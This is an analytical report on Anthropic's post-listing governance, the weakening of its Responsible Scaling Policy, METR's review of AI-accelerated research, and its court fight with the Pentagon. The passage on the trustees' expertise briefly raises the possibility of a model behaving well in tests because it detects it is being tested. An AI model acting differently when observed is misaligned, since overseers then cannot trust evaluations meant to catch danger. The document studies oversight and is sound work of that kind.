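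Extra votes for founders are common in technology companies, and 41 percent of all American listings in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which will not weaken the founders' joint control. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), two charities have permanently given their votes to Dario Amodei, so management also keeps the votes on some donated shares.

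A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes, so any four can decide while all seven remain. If no majority agrees, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

The trust's four-to-three majority on the board is less secure than it appears, because one of its four seats has a "designated" status. If the trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the change to an employee vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on that committee. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, the same number as the founders, and needs the approval of the committee or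 the employees to fill the seventh.

In late October 2026, one of the board seats that the trust fills was also empty. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. A vote that split along those lines would have tied three to three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, as the LessWrong user loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Until the trust fills the empty seat, its directors cannot outvote the others.

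Anthropic's employees can reject a new director by vote, which gives them a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023 by threatening to resign. They hold this vote through Class E stock, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. But most of them also own ordinary shares, so they have a financial interest in growth that the trustees lack.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent. Even together, they cannot elect a director. If either sells its Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain a vote, which belongs to the buyer.

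### Who can overrule the trust

For years it was unclear whether investors could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it and that Anthropic had not published the details. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, until November 2025 holders of 75 percent of the relevant votes could amend its terms, as could a majority of the founders' stock together with a majority of the preferred stock. Other reports gave the threshold as 85 percent rather than 75.

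By early October 2026, Anthropic's charter no longer contained any way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock required its consent and large majorities of other classes. Loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published the agreement on 26 October with its other listing documents.

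Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust without the support of outside investors. Outside investors would need the founders' support to do so.

The same supermajority thresholds would protect the trust from the founders much less now than they did before the listing. At that time, a threshold of 85 percent meant that almost every large investor had to agree, which protected the trust from both investors and founders. If that threshold applied to the general vote today, the founders would start with 50.1 percent and need only 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes. At 75 percent, they would need only about half of the Class A votes.

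Delaware law gives the trust some further protection, because shareholders cannot amend a company's charter unless its board first proposes the change. The founders would have enough votes to approve an ordinary amendment, but if the trust had filled all its seats, they would need the support of at least one director besides their own three to get the board to propose it.

Outsiders would also find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce it. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that other shareholders can do so only if they have held 10 percent of the relevant voting stock for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. About a third of Anthropic's stock has no vote, so at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 10 percent of the rest is about $100 billion. That is 50,000 times the $2 million stake an investor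 needs to sue a listed PBC's directors.

### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1 percent. If only three were left, two of them could decide how to use it.

After the founder share disappears, Class A shareholders will control the general vote for the first time. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust will still elect a majority of the board, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. The Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, explains that the directors will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Companies once used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer had to win elections in more than one year to gain control.

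Anthropic has planned for the possibility of someone who does not care about its mission acquiring the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This is weaker protection than a trust that supports the mission, because directors chosen by the new owner would decide what the provisions required.

### Money and suppliers

Anthropic's public offering raised about $81 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same time. Extra shares that the banks had an option to buy brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. Anthropic already had $131 billion before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, so it now has roughly $250 billion, minus whatever it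 has spent in the meantime.

Anthropic's contracts commit it to paying roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would need more than 13 years of revenue to cover these commitments, even if it spent nothing on anything else. Anthropic is counting on its revenue to keep growing quickly.

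The seven private buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The first five sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All seven received Class N stock, so none gained a vote. But they profit from Anthropic's growth as both owners and suppliers, and some also lend it money.

Broadcom has the most complicated relationship with Anthropic. It leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, and Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of paying the rent in cash. Rijo found that the notes carry 9 percent annual interest, rising to 13 percent for notes issued while Anthropic is breaching certain terms. The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of deferred rent becomes about $1.09 billion after a year. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20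 November.

Some of the suppliers' money came with conditions. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and Google could make up to $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets that Anthropic has not disclosed. With the listing, Google paid $10 billion for shares at once, which cut the financing still available under its agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD paid $2.5 billion of its $5 billion. Anthropic therefore has $12.5 billion that might otherwise have depended on meeting these conditions.

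### Would missed revenue affect safety decisions?

Sharma, who serves on an international committee for AI standards, asks investors to imagine that safety staff want to delay a launch. The company has already promised customers the model and booked the computers, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall in the quarter's results. Someone then has to accept missing the target.

Anthropic could afford such a delay, and few safety-first projects have had as much money to support one. Sharma suggests that companies calculate the cost of a 90-day pause before they approve a launch. A quarter of the coming year's commitments is about $18 billion, and Anthropic has more than ten times that in cash. Its existing models would also keep earning money during the pause.

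A delay of a year or more would be different because Anthropic's computing contracts run for many years. It signed them expecting its models to keep improving and its sales to keep rising. If OpenAI or Google took its customers during a long pause, Anthropic would still owe money under these contracts. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If Anthropic believes this, it has a strong reason to keep developing AI regardless of who votes at its annual meeting.

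Outside shareholders can also exert pressure without votes, by selling their shares. A falling share price reduces the value of employees' pay and makes it easier for rivals to hire them. It affects the founders less directly, since each intends to give away most of their fortune. A founder with 240 million shares held stock worth about $21 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, and would keep about $4 billion after donating 80 percent. A lower price would still reduce what the founders can give to the causes they want to support.

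The same applies to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company created in October with 5 percent of its shares. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund could pay for large donations or help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund has no power over the company. Anthropic owns the fund, and the fund's shares have no vote.

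Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks properly and can go ahead. A board committee on safety and risk, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, helps oversee these decisions. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If trustees thought the chief executive was about to release a dangerous model, they would normally have to either persuade the directors to stop the release or replace some of them.

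One important exception is that both the board and the trust must approve Anthropic's risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little danger beyond what other companies' AI already poses. Companies are likely to use that argument when a rival has just released something similar and waiting would be expensive. This gives the trust something close to a veto when commercial pressure is high, but not if management concludes that the model is safe in its own right.

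OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trustees do, but the trustees are more independent of their company because none of them sits on its board.

### What the trustees have done

The trust's clearest influence so far has been on who sits on the board. It chose Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, two of whom now form the committee that oversees safety. Trustees also advise the company's leaders in private and wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company measures its progress against its mission. The trust is not publicly known to have dismissed a director over safety, blocked a model or forced management to change course.

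This may mean that Anthropic's management has given the trustees little to object to. Private advice can also change a decision without leaving a public trace. But nobody knows whether the trust's power would survive determined opposition. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders might leave with him, and the board could face a revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023.

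### Anthropic's case and its critics

Anthropic argues that neither ordinary investors nor a single founder should control such a dangerous technology. In its filing, it called the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from shareholders. An activist investor therefore cannot vote them out for delaying a profitable model. Public investors knew this when they bought shares at $83 each.

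Critics have long said that the trust was too secretive to judge. Four days before Anthropic published the trust agreement, the Wall Street Journal still described the trust as opaque in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Publication answered much of that complaint because outsiders can now read the rules, but they can't see the trustees' discussions or the redacted revenue targets in the suppliers' contracts. Daniela Amodei wrote in the Public Benefit Report that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's claims of progress "on faith".

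The objection about the founders' power is harder to answer. The arrangement protects the founders when they are more cautious than their investors. It is much less useful if the founders are the ones who want to move faster, because they control three board seats, have a member on the committee that can contest a fourth, and can overrule the trust with the employees' help. Coxon blamed Anthropic's racing on its staff's distrust of rivals, which protection from shareholders would not change.

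Anthropic could reply that the founders know more about the technology than any trustee and have given up most of the money they might have made by rushing. Both points have some merit, but neither would protect the public if the founders misjudged a risk. Employees would then be the most important check on the founders, but many might side with the people they chose to work for.

Mowshowitz makes a separate criticism of the trust, calling it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic describes its trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but none of the current four made a career in that field. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did. He left the trust in 2024 and is now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

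The trustees may not need to be alignment researchers, since their main job is to choose good directors. Fontaine and Stubbs know national security, which matters to a company that has been in court against the Pentagon, and Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies must prove their products safe before selling them. But the trustees also have to approve some risk reports, which depend on technical questions such as whether a model that behaved well in tests had detected that it was being tested. Without an expert of their own, they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff to interpret the results. They could appoint an alignment researcher to the vacant fifth place at any time.

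## Anthropic's promise to stop, and its removal

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes the risk reports that the company's trustees sometimes have to approve. In the first version, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

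### How the policy worked until 2026

A safety framework consists of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and decides in advance what safeguards a model with that capability would need. Staff then test new models. If one has the capability, the company must have the safeguards ready before it goes further.

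Anthropic arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 includes filters against dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the October 2024 version as keeping a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment was unilateral, meaning that it applied whatever rivals did.

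Anthropic judged its own compliance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, had the final say, and they still do. The board had to consult the trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent, so the directors could drop the promise to stop if they no longer wanted it.

Anthropic admitted to small breaches in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the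 main danger came from many users getting past the filters. Both changes are defensible, but Anthropic relaxed each rule just as following it became inconvenient.

### What governs a pause now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, that no insider could either, including the chief executive, and that the model has not acquired dangerous goals.

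Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under its own, more modest plans, it will run ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish a risk report every three to six months.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay a model. The version of July 2026 keeps the same conditions.

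| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
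| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Any other situation | No delay, though it "would strongly consider" one |

"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help make biological weapons, but it no longer promises to delay because of that danger.

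The first row turns the lead-time calculation into a rule. If a new system needs ten months of safety work and Anthropic is six months ahead, it has promised to wait less than six months, because it may resume once its lead is no longer significant. Anthropic promises nothing in a close race where at least one company is careless, which is also the case where the race models predict the most danger.

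### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason for removing the promise was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that he and his colleagues did not feel it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

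Another argument is that a strict promise gives everyone involved in assessing a model a reason to conclude that it has not quite crossed a threshold, because crossing it would oblige the company to stop. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier research threshold, AI R&D-4. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

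Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, argued for the new version of the policy. He had helped to promote such policies in 2023, before he joined the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. Karnofsky also thought treating every revision as a betrayal makes people afraid to admit that a policy isn't working.

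### The criticisms

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic gave up a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Competitors were already racing in 2023, so the company knew when it made the promise that keeping it might put it at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

Anthropic had presented its policy as an example for other companies, and the policy influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. A rival that had copied the promise to stop would now have good reason to drop it too.

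In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, before declaring that any model had crossed the threshold in question. It could have kept the promise and interpreted its tests leniently for another year. Critics could answer that a company that expects to be tempted to weaken its rules should make them harder to change, for example by requiring the trust's consent. Anthropic has since given the trust the right to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but the board still only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

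### How OpenAI and Google allow for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the opposite default, under which its safeguards apply unless a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI may then lower its requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm what the rival did, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

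The difference matters most when a company knows little about its competitors. In that case, OpenAI's safeguards stay in force, while Anthropic is free to go ahead. OpenAI's promise is stronger on paper, but it had a practical weakness: OpenAI built a model in its most dangerous category without first writing the safeguards for that category.

Google DeepMind commits to less than OpenAI does. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole field, arguing that they protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

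### Unilateral and conditional promises

If one company promises to stop whatever its rivals do, a rival that would rather slow down can do so without fear of being overtaken by that company, at least while the stop lasts. But a rival determined to race can use the stop to move ahead. A conditional promise gives that rival no such chance, and it gives a careful rival some assurance that its caution will be matched.

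Companies can all keep conditional commitments without any of them slowing down. Suppose two companies both adopt the second row of Anthropic's table. Each must delay only if the other has strong safeguards, so if neither has them, both can continue without breaking a promise. The condition for delaying is harder to meet with more competitors. If each of three rivals independently has an 80 percent chance of having good enough safeguards, the chance that all three do is 51 percent, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they do.

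Conditional promises should make staff more honest, because reporting a dangerous result no longer shuts down the company's main project. But an honest report also has less effect if the company doesn't have to act on it. A company could reduce this problem by attaching a moderate consequence to each threshold, such as a short delay for outside review, so that a borderline result would not threaten the whole business.

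A unilateral promise is much easier for the public to check than Anthropic's current one. Outsiders need to know whether the model crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards were ready and whether the company stopped. To check the current promise, they would also need to know how far ahead the company was and what it knew about its competitors, which is among the information AI companies guard most closely.

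### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the first serious test of the new policy. In February 2026 the company said a model would reach the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April the company explained that "progress" referred to AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

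The July version gives the example of a normal year in which companies use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so that effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years of growth, an 81-fold increase, into one year.

Under that version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, provided that the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

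These revisions made the definition clearer, but Anthropic was also changing the threshold while approaching it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule. He wants them to meet a much higher standard of evidence when they change a rule in response to a pending event, and to honour thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count.

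### METR's findings

In May, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI in the public version of its next report, but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below two, which the company thought was probably too high, but it conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been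 more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR published a larger study the same day, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were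 closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Under a strict promise, a company in this position could avoid a pause without lying, just by choosing a method that gave a figure below two.

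METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is legitimate, since a description of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help rivals do the same. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment.

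METR at least had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had weaker terms. It was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions.

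Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks a doubling is more alarming than it sounds. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training, so for better methods alone to double overall progress, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, output grows with the square root of the work, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

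### What crossing the threshold required

In its listing documents in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's study as showing that Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

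The declaration partly supports the argument that a less strict promise leads to more honest assessments. Anthropic acknowledged crossing a major threshold shortly before its stock market listing, when doing so could have unsettled investors.

 Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to speak, because a company that sells shares must disclose important risks.

The August report suggests the opposite. By then, no automatic pause depended on the answer, yet Anthropic still gave the public a more reassuring version than its internal one. The company evidently still had some reason to stay below the threshold, even without the penalty.

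Under the policy in force until February, Anthropic would have had to stop if it reached dramatic acceleration without the required safeguards. Under the July version, crossing the threshold mainly increases outside scrutiny. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the danger, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in the company. Because Anthropic based its declaration on future models, it could argue that this duty does not apply to its current ones.

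The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it could apply already. But it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic is unlikely to have either. OpenAI is close behind or ahead, depending on the measure, and admits that it cannot yet make rigorous safety cases. Companies also hide the relevant evidence from one another, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's study.

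Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused in response. Mowshowitz interprets its October filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators even if others don't, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 has required part of this system since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they set thresholds and choose safeguards. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

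SB 53 does not require companies to promise to stop. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have lawfully dropped its 2023 promise even if the promise had been in its SB 53 framework.

Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law. The same is true of OpenAI, which has one voluntary framework and another for legal compliance. Not For Private Gain points out that the voluntary framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the legal one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The group also notes claims that OpenAI broke California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

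The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

Under the code's safety chapter, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. As written, this rule applies whatever rivals do, so a company cannot excuse itself simply by pointing to a competitor. The rule is closer to Anthropic's 2023 promise than to its current policy. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can question them.

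## Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon

Governments influence AI companies as customers as well as regulators. In 2026 the US government wanted to use Anthropic's models with fewer restrictions. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a risk to national security and tried to cut it off from federal agencies and their contractors. A safety-first project cannot produce political support for itself, and the government's support for Anthropic had turned into open hostility.

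### The two uses in dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

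That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and a promise to obey the law would not stop it from using AI to combine them into profiles of millions of people.

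Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides mainly disagreed over who would decide on such uses.

### The government's argument

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, thinks a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (Thayer, 2026). Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they cannot remove Anthropic's directors.

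The Pentagon also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. During an attack, there might be no time to call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

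These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could switch and offered to help. The same reasons are weaker grounds for restricting Anthropic's business with anyone else. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

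On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

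Amodei publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that Anthropic supported the use of AI in national defence and had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

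A supply chain designation normally only lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems, including products that reach those systems through another contractor. Congress wrote the older of the two relevant laws because it feared attacks through foreign technology. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied such a designation to an American company.

Hegseth's announcement would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. A company that sold boots to the army, for example, would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll. Taken literally, the ban would also have stopped Amazon and Google, which work for the Pentagon, from supplying Anthropic. They provide much of its computing power, and Anthropic could hardly have continued to train models without them.

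Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

### Why two courts disagreed

The California case concerned section 3252, a law on the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

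Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had granted it a top secret security clearance. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the argument reached the press. In his four-page memorandum of 2 March justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, that the government should have given it a chance to respond before acting, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with it. The Pentagon could still choose to buy from another supplier.

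The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition of risk. In April the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. The 2018 act covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow. A company that trains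 its model to refuse a lawful military task could therefore count as a risk, even if it is open about this.

The majority also rejected the free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It found any mistake over advance notice harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the act lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deliberate and deceptive subversion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also reports her warning that any company replacing Anthropic would likewise have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

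The two rulings conflict over why the government acted. Michael's memorandum mentioned both the contract terms and the press, so each court had some evidence for its answer. The rulings do not directly contradict each other on what counts as a risk, because the courts applied different definitions. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

They also disagreed about how much Anthropic could interfere with Claude. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government eventually stopped relying on the claim that it could. The remaining worry was that Anthropic might alter the next version. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to check like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were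 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

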